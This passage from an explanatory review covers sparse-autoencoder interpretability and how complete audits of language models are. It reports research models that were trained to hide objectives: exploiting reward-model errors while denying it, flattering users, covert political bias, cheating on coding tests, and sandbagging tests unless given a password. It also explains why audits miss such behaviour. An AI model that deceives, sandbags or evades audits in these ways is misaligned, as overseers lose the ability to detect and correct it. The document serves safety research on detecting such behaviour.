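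The model predicted physics text more accurately when its activations were replaced with the specialised SAE's reconstructions than with those of the general SAE. The specialised SAE's latents also covered a larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers. A dictionary of the same size can therefore capture more rare concepts if its training text contains more of them.

Muhamed and colleagues also tried a training objective that gives more weight to the examples the SAE handles worst. If Lᵢ is the loss on example i, it replaces the average loss over N examples with

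(1/t) · log[(1/N) Σᵢ exp(t·Lᵢ)].

Losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5 average 2, but with t = 2 this formula gives 4.3, so training concentrates on the example with the loss of 5. The researchers report that a dictionary trained this way detected more rare concepts but gave less precise control over each one.

Specialised training requires an auditor to know which subject to look for. That is reasonable for a suspected capability, such as detailed knowledge of a dangerous pathogen. Specialised training wouldn't help find a secret trigger that nobody suspects, because the auditor would have no examples to start from.

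### Two sanity checks

Researchers usually have no list of a model's true features, so they judge SAEs by indirect scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how informative those scores are, first on artificial activations with known features, then on real activations with deliberately handicapped SAEs.

#### Known features

They built the artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and could use about 20 per input, so it had enough capacity to represent every direction. They counted a direction as recovered if some latent pointed almost the same way.

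In the more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times as common as others. All four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and TopK, the best, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all of those were among the most common.

An SAE can explain so much with so few features because the common ones account for most of the variance. The frequencies in the experiment imply that the most common 9 per cent of directions made up about 59 per cent of all appearances. The 71 per cent figure is also within the range for real SAEs. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, explained at least 65 per cent of the variance.

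When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so the task was possible. BatchTopK, which selects the largest pre-activations across a batch rather than for each input, recovered 3 of 3,200 directions but still explained about two-thirds of the variance.

#### Handicapped SAEs

For the other check, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B with part of each SAE frozen or constrained. In one group, the decoder directions stayed fixed at random values. In a second, training could move the decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, the encoder directions stayed fixed at random values, so training could change only each latent's threshold and decoder direction.

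The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents per input. The concept test measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept such as the topic of a news story, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing test checks whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Concept test | Editing test |
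|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Dead latents were rare throughout, at 0.1 per cent for fully trained SAEs, 0.5 per cent with a fixed decoder and only 1 per cent with a fixed encoder, even though chance determined what the latents responded to in that last case.

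Automated labels didn't separate the SAEs well either. They correctly predicted where a latent would fire 90 per cent of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88 per cent for the one whose decoder stayed near its random start.

The handicapped SAEs were only partly random, because half of each one could still learn. A decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, with a useful direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The full SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 on the concept test, and in 20 of 30 on the editing test.

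The artificial data can show directly that an SAE missed features, but its features appear independently of each other, unlike real ones. The handicapped SAEs use real activations, but they can't show what share of the model's features a trained SAE missed, only that a good score is weak evidence that an SAE found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict on SAEs.

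Tests can be more discriminating when someone has already listed the concepts. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched the latents of image SAEs to attributes that people had labelled. They then changed one attribute, such as making a bird's plain belly striped, and checked whether the matched latents responded. Of the measures they compared, only the quality of the matches and the response to changes reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less well to the changes. This kind of test can't reveal that a concept is missing if nobody labelled it.

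### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If a dictionary were a complete list of the model's features, retraining it from different random starting weights (a different seed) should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features across seeds. TopK SAEs varied more across seeds than those with an L1 penalty.

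In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2. They treated two latents as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. More training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

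An SAE's latents can change from run to run even when it has missed nothing. If several features lie in the same plane, many pairs of directions span that plane equally well, so each run may produce a different pair and still capture the whole plane. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in one plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while latents for the 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable latents from one run also spanned much the same space as those from another, though this doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

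The unstable latents had little effect on average. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions less. But the unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones, mostly on details such as word fragments and punctuation, and an average over ordinary text gives little weight to rare inputs. An unusual string of characters is a plausible secret trigger, so an auditor has reason to look at these latents too.

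A dictionary that explains more variance can be less reproducible. With about 64 latents active per input, a TopK SAE explained 89 per cent of the variance, compared with 83 per cent for an SAE with an L1 penalty and similar sparsity. But about 10 per cent of the TopK SAE's latents were unstable, compared with only 0.3 per cent for the L1 SAE.

### Live latents that the model does not use

In the three-coordinate example, the output y doesn't depend on h₂. The latent for h₂ fires often and is accurate, but changing it would never change the output. Training rewards an SAE for reconstructing whatever varies, including variation that later layers don't use.

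Researchers can test whether a latent matters in a real model by setting it to zero (ablation) or raising it (steering). Ablation can make a latent look less important than it is. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives two reasons: other latents may carry the same information, and the model may recover it from a different token.

Steering can have the opposite problem. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) examines published latents that respond to whether a model recognises the name of a person or thing. Steering them can change whether the model declines to answer. But swapping the latents' natural values between recognised and unrecognised names reproduced only a small fraction of the normal difference in the model's behaviour. Large artificial changes to latents can therefore control a behaviour that the model usually produces mostly by other means.

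A live latent can also fail to fire when the feature it seems to represent is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found this in a small artificial network that stored some features as opposites. Suppose one feature is (1, 0), another is (−1, 0), and a latent points along (1, 0). The latent fires for the first feature, but its pre-activation for the second is −1, so it outputs zero. Researchers who ignore sign when comparing directions would count both features as perfectly recovered.

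In a well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 recovered features had a matching latent that never fired for them, and in a poorer one, 3 of 18 did. Bal's abstract gives a rate of up to 77 per cent, but that comes from an earlier run and mostly counts matches too weak to qualify as recovered. In a published SAE for GPT-2, the same was true of 1 of 7 recovered concepts, but seven is too few to estimate a rate. Counting dead latents wouldn't reveal the problem, because such a latent can fire regularly for something else.

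### Comparing the measures

An auditor who wants evidence that a dictionary is complete usually has three numbers: the death rate, the explained variance, and the increase in the model's loss when ĥ replaces h.

| Measure | Result in the three-coordinate example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate | 0% | Any direction without a latent |
| Explained variance | 99.92% | Rare or small directions, and latents that point the wrong way |
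| Rise in loss | 0.0005 on average, if the loss rises by 5 on each rare input | Large errors on rare inputs, and latents that point the wrong way |

The death rate is the weakest evidence because it doesn't measure the error. A very high rate suggests wasted capacity, since reviving dead latents can improve a dictionary. But dictionaries with fixed random encoders can also have a low rate, and the most complete of the three Claude dictionaries had the highest rate.

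Explained variance does measure the error, but it treats all variance as equally important. If the two latents in the example had pointed along h₁ and h₃ instead, the dictionary would have explained only 50 per cent of the variance, but it would still have been enough to predict the output exactly on every input.

Explained variance can even be higher for a wrong dictionary than for a correct one. Suppose two perpendicular features often appear together, each with a strength of 1, and the SAE may use only one latent per input. When both features appear, a latent for either one alone leaves a squared error of 1, while a latent that points halfway between them leaves none. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this with 50 artificial features, about 11 of them present at a time. When an SAE could use only 5 latents per input, a trained dictionary that mixed features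 had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features. They argue that most SAEs in common use allow too few active latents, so this may affect real audits.

The rise in loss is the best of the three measures because it weights each part of the error by its effect on the model's predictions. In the example, it would correctly show no rise for the dictionary of h₁ and h₃. But it can't show whether individual latents are correct, since any set of latents that reconstructs h well will score well. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs whose decoders stayed near their random initialization scored close to fully trained ReLU SAEs, and sometimes beat them.

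All three numbers also depend on the test text. If a trigger never appears in that text, the dictionary can lack a latent for it without changing any of them.

### What a partial dictionary can still do

Even a dictionary that misses a great deal can find things nobody was looking for. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, flattery, bias and security flaws in code without specifying these in advance, as a test of known concepts would require. Changing the latents also changed the model's output in ways that fitted their labels. They warn, however, that finding a latent for deception doesn't show that a model deceives anyone. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as a useful way to break down activations, not as an exhaustive list of features. Auditing contests, which the next section covers, test that usefulness more directly.

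SAEs also seem to pick up structure that the model learned in training. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The automated labels could still score well, but far fewer latents reappeared across seeds than for the trained GPT-2. The researchers also pooled latents from several runs, kept the most reproducible ones and briefly trained the resulting dictionary, which explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

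An auditor can also measure what the dictionary misses on each input. In the three-coordinate example, the error has length 4 on the rare input and zero on every other, so ranking inputs by error length would put the rare one first. Real errors are never zero, so the missing direction would have to add enough error to stand out. Engels and colleagues could predict 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in squared error length from the activation, so an auditor could look for errors much larger than predicted. Whether that would expose a real trigger is an open question.

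To test a specific behaviour, the auditor can run the model on the same input once with h and once with ĥ. If the behaviour disappears with ĥ, the latents alone don't account for it, and the auditor can report that along with the size of the error.

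## What interpretability audits inspected, found and missed

Researchers can test an auditing method by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Because the researchers know the behaviour, they can see what the audit missed and sometimes work out why. In the failures explained so far, auditors mostly lacked the right data or inputs, or misread evidence they had. None of the explanations involves a unit that never fires.

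### Anthropic's blind auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic gave a version of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers to imitate human judges. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They used made-up documents to teach Claude about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47 of them. Claude also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. Further training taught it not to admit this aim.

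Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. After a period of open-ended work, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth was the only one without access to the training data. The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the very small set of training documents that described the errors.

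The best team used SAEs to find the training documents about the errors of reward models, after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The team gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", searched the active latents, and found one that responded most strongly to those documents.

That latent probably fires very rarely on ordinary text, which seldom discusses reward models. If an auditor had first run the dictionary on a few million tokens of news and fiction and discarded every latent that never fired, they might have lost the one that led to the answer.

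The SAE was not essential to this discovery, because semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, found the same kind of documents from the same prompt. The SAE did better when the researchers started from a symptom, a chocolate omelette recipe the model had written. Semantic search on the recipe returned only more recipes, but the latents active while the model wrote it included some about reward-model errors. The researchers switched those latents on and off and confirmed that the latents caused the model to add chocolate.

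Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and notes that a few documents are unlikely to explain everything that is wrong with a real model. The auditors also knew something was wrong, so they could keep looking until they found it. An auditor of an ordinary model may find nothing and then have to decide whether the search was thorough enough.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

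Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench so that researchers could repeat such tests on many models. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and combined each way with a weaker or a stronger method of training the model not to confess. This gave 56 models.

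The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Each overall success rate comes from 896 runs, 16 per model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
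| Supplying the start of the answer, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second model to write the prompts. When the agent wrote its own prompts for the same techniques, none did better than ordinary chat.

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The five white-box tools together raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

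The SAE tool showed the agent only a small part of the model's activity. It ran the model on 50 fixed prompts, read the activations at one of its 80 layers and kept the 50 most active latents for each token. Claude Haiku then discarded latents that described low-level matters such as syntax, along with any tokens whose latents had no common theme. The agent couldn't change the prompts, so if it suspected that the model treated certain users differently, it couldn't use the tool to see which latents fired for those users.

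The company Goodfire had made the dictionary for the original Llama 3.3 70B. If the later training gave a model a new direction, the dictionary might have no latent for it. The tool's published description gives the layer, the prompts and the filters, but not the death rate or the reconstruction error on the altered models.

### Silent during the audit, or silent on all tested data

A latent that does not fire on 50 prompts may fire regularly on other text. To see how many such latents there could be, suppose a dictionary has 100,000 latents, of which 100 fire on each token and 1,000 never fire even on a very large sample.

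The tool's prompts all began with the same system prompt, a short text stating the model's identity. In a model such as Llama, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a shared opening activates the same latents every time. Suppose the prompts contain 800 tokens without these repeats, and the latents fire 80,000 times on them. Even if no latent fired twice, 20,000 would stay silent, which is 20 times the number that never fire on the large sample.

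The real number of silent latents would be higher, because similar prompts activate many of the same latents. If the latents that fired did so on an average of ten tokens each, only 8,000 would fire. The other 92,000 would be silent during the audit, and 91,000 of those would be live.

Keeping only the top 50 latents per token also leaves out some active latents, because it keeps 40,000 of the 80,000 firings. If each latent kept appears ten times, the list contains 4,000 latents, or 4 per cent of the dictionary, before the filters remove any. An auditor could easily mistake the 1 per cent death rate for evidence of nearly complete coverage.

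By the rule of three, if a latent never fires on 800 independent tokens, the auditor can rule out only firing rates above about 1 in 270, and tokens from 50 similar prompts are far from independent. In this example, reviving every dead latent would give the auditor at most 1,000 more latents to examine, while better prompts could add up to 91,000.

### Why the SAE tool seldom helped

Sheshadri and colleagues offer three explanations for why tools that turn up relevant evidence don't always help the agent. The agent may use them too little. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. A noisy tool can also distract the agent from questions that would have worked. And even with good evidence, the agent may fail to form the right hypothesis.

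One group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. When an agent audited these models with SAEs, the tool listed relevant latents about the input and output formats of programming contests. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never tested for this kind of cheating. Since the relevant latents fired and the agent saw them, neither dead latents nor a narrow choice of prompts can explain the failure.

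SAEs made a large difference in one case. Some models expressed scepticism about regulating AI when a conversation turned to specific laws. One version had learned this from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The agent found that version's behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. Latents about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. Generic prompts were enough in this case to reveal a behaviour that normally appears only in a particular context. However, the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, and in 15 runs with each of two tools that generate varied prompts.

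Latents that never fired during the audit may explain some of the other failures. One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally, and none of the white-box tools helped the agent find it. If none of the 50 prompts came from such a researcher, a latent for that situation might well not have fired. The agent did much better when it used varied prompts to make the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to test how it treated people from different companies. The agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

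AuditBench could show whether the prompts or the dictionary were at fault, because each behaviour has a known trigger. Researchers could run the SAE on conversations in which the model shows the behaviour. If a relevant latent fires there but not on the generic prompts, the prompts were too narrow. If no relevant latent fires, they could check whether the behaviour depends on the reconstruction error, and then whether a dictionary with fewer dead latents captures what was missing. Dead latents would be a plausible cause only if that dictionary does capture it.

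None of the 12 tools in AuditBench examines individual neurons, so its results can't show whether any of the hidden behaviours depended on neurons that were silent on ordinary text.

### Looking for models that hide their abilities

Sandbagging is when a model conceals what it can do, for example by deliberately failing a test of dangerous capabilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest in which a red team prepared five language models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. Two models did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team.

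In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations and meant here to detect deception. The team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. In the second phase, it had 80 more person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. It classified two correctly.

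The blue team's final verdict was that Oak, one of the sandbagging models, was harmless. Oak underperformed only on a set of computer-security challenges. Fine-tuning a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance on the test the answer came from, but the team had fine-tuned Oak only on other kinds of tasks, which did not improve its security results. The same approach worked on the other sandbagging model, Cedar, which underperformed more widely. Training Cedar on one science question also raised its scores on the security challenges and on noughts and crosses. The team therefore missed Oak because its fine-tuning inputs did not cover the security challenges.

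The blue team did not use SAEs during the contest because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, the researchers applied Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to Cedar and Oak, knowing that both were sandbagging. Some of the most active latents on the tests concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal. These latents tended to appear more often in Cedar and Oak than in the original Llama, and Taylor and colleagues say an auditor could take this as weak evidence of sandbagging.

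Another latent, labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", seemed more directly relevant. The gap between the latent's activity on the tests and on ordinary instructions was larger in Cedar than in the original Llama or in Cedar with the password. But it was not among the most active latents, so an auditor who looked only at those would have missed it. It stood out mainly because it was unusually inactive on ordinary instructions, and its activity was only weakly related to how much Cedar underperformed. The blue team would also have found the comparison much harder, because it had neither the original model nor the password.

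An auditor who looked further down the list would find more latents like this one, but also more false alarms. When the researchers ran the original Llama on the same tests, its most active latent concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model had not refused anything. An auditor could have mistaken even this top latent for a sign of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues remain divided on how much SAEs would have helped the blue team.

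AuditBench can't measure false alarms of this kind, because each of its models has a hidden behaviour. The sandbagging contest includes harmless models, but five models and one blue team are too few to estimate an error rate.

### What developers say about coverage

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how Anthropic trained the models in question, and an assessment of their alignment.

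The argument's eight main claims include some about the models' covert abilities and the measures that would limit harm if a model were misaligned, but none is that Anthropic has examined every unit or explained all of a model's computation. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, likewise draws on experience with earlier models, monitoring of training, and tests of how well the model can keep secrets or reason without showing its work.

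The August report lists as a limitation that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. The units behind such behaviour may never fire during an audit if the audit doesn't include the situation that triggers it.

It is unclear how widely developers publish the reconstruction errors of the dictionaries they use in such assessments, or the share of latents that never fire. To judge an audit's completeness, readers would also need to know which layers and inputs the auditors used and how many of the latents that fired were examined.

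METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment part of Anthropic's argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples withheld from the public version.

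The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of the report, so the reviewers assessed Anthropic's account of its models, not the models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it made no redactions and that they did not change their conclusions.

Their doubt about detection can be put in numbers. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that a model without one always passes the audit. If the audit finds hidden behaviours 58 per cent of the time, as the best tool in AuditBench did, a pass lowers the auditor's estimate to

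(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5 per cent.

On the hardest group of models in AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent. At that rate, a pass lowers the estimated probability of a problem only to 8 per cent. Real audits probably find problems less often, because the AuditBench agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. A smaller share of never-firing units would make a pass more convincing only if it improved the audit's chance of finding a real problem.

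### Whether an audit has to be complete

Barez and colleagues warn that partial coverage can create false confidence. In their example, a team examines 30 per cent of a model's computation and reports finding no deception circuit, though one could be in the other 70 per cent. The example assumes that someone can measure the share of computation examined, which is harder than counting units.

In another of their examples, a safety team examines 1,000 latents that seem relevant to malicious behaviour. It finds none that contributes to deception and concludes that the model has become safer. But a latent with a harmless-sounding label could still contribute to deception, and the team would not have selected it.

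They recommend that auditors state what share of the behaviours, features or computations they examined, and with which tools, and limit their conclusions accordingly. An auditor who found nothing suspicious with AuditBench's SAE tool could report that, at one layer and on 50 prompts, no relevant latent both ranked among the 50 most active on any token and passed the filters. That is much weaker than saying that the model has no hidden behaviour. Failing to find a mechanism in the SAE also doesn't show that the model lacks it, because the SAE and the model may work differently.

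Even a very detailed analysis may not settle how a network works. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A 2023 paper proposed one algorithm that the networks might use, a 2024 paper argued that this account was incomplete and proposed another, and a 2025 paper found both incomplete and offered a broader explanation that included them.

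The same survey also sets out the opposing view, that audits can be useful without being complete. On this view, fully understanding a model before release may be impractical or even counterproductive. Partial understanding combined with strong behavioural safeguards may be safe enough for general services, and waiting for more would delay both the benefits of AI and the lessons of real use. Complete coverage would also take a lot of computing. Training one kind of interpretable replacement for the internals of a 9-billion-parameter model can already take thousands of hours on specialised chips, and the largest models are far bigger. Barez and colleagues favour letting developers release most services once they meet rigorous practical thresholds, with exceptions for high-stakes areas.

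The auditing games give this view some support. The best team in Anthropic's game needed one informative latent, not a complete dictionary. Some methods need no dictionary. The survey cites 2024 research in which MacDiarmid and colleagues detected deceptive behaviour in models with hidden triggers directly from the models' activations. But these methods also have weaknesses. In the sandbagging contest, the red team's odd habits set off the probes on harmless models.

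The disagreement matters most when an audit finds nothing. If auditors find a latent and confirm that it causes a harmful behaviour, unexamined units don't weaken that finding. If they find nothing, they need a reason to believe they would have found a problem if one existed. Having examined everything could be one reason, but a good record of finding planted behaviours is another, and it doesn't require a list of every unit. For audits, Barez and colleagues prioritise testing on real cases and recall, which is the share of real problems that a method finds.

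Success at finding planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that emerge by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model to have one narrow behaviour changes a small, interpretable part of its internal activity, which may make that behaviour easier to find. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools ranged from 22.2 to 51.3 per cent depending on how the researchers had trained the models. An auditor who doesn't know how a hidden behaviour arose can't tell which of those rates, if any, applies.
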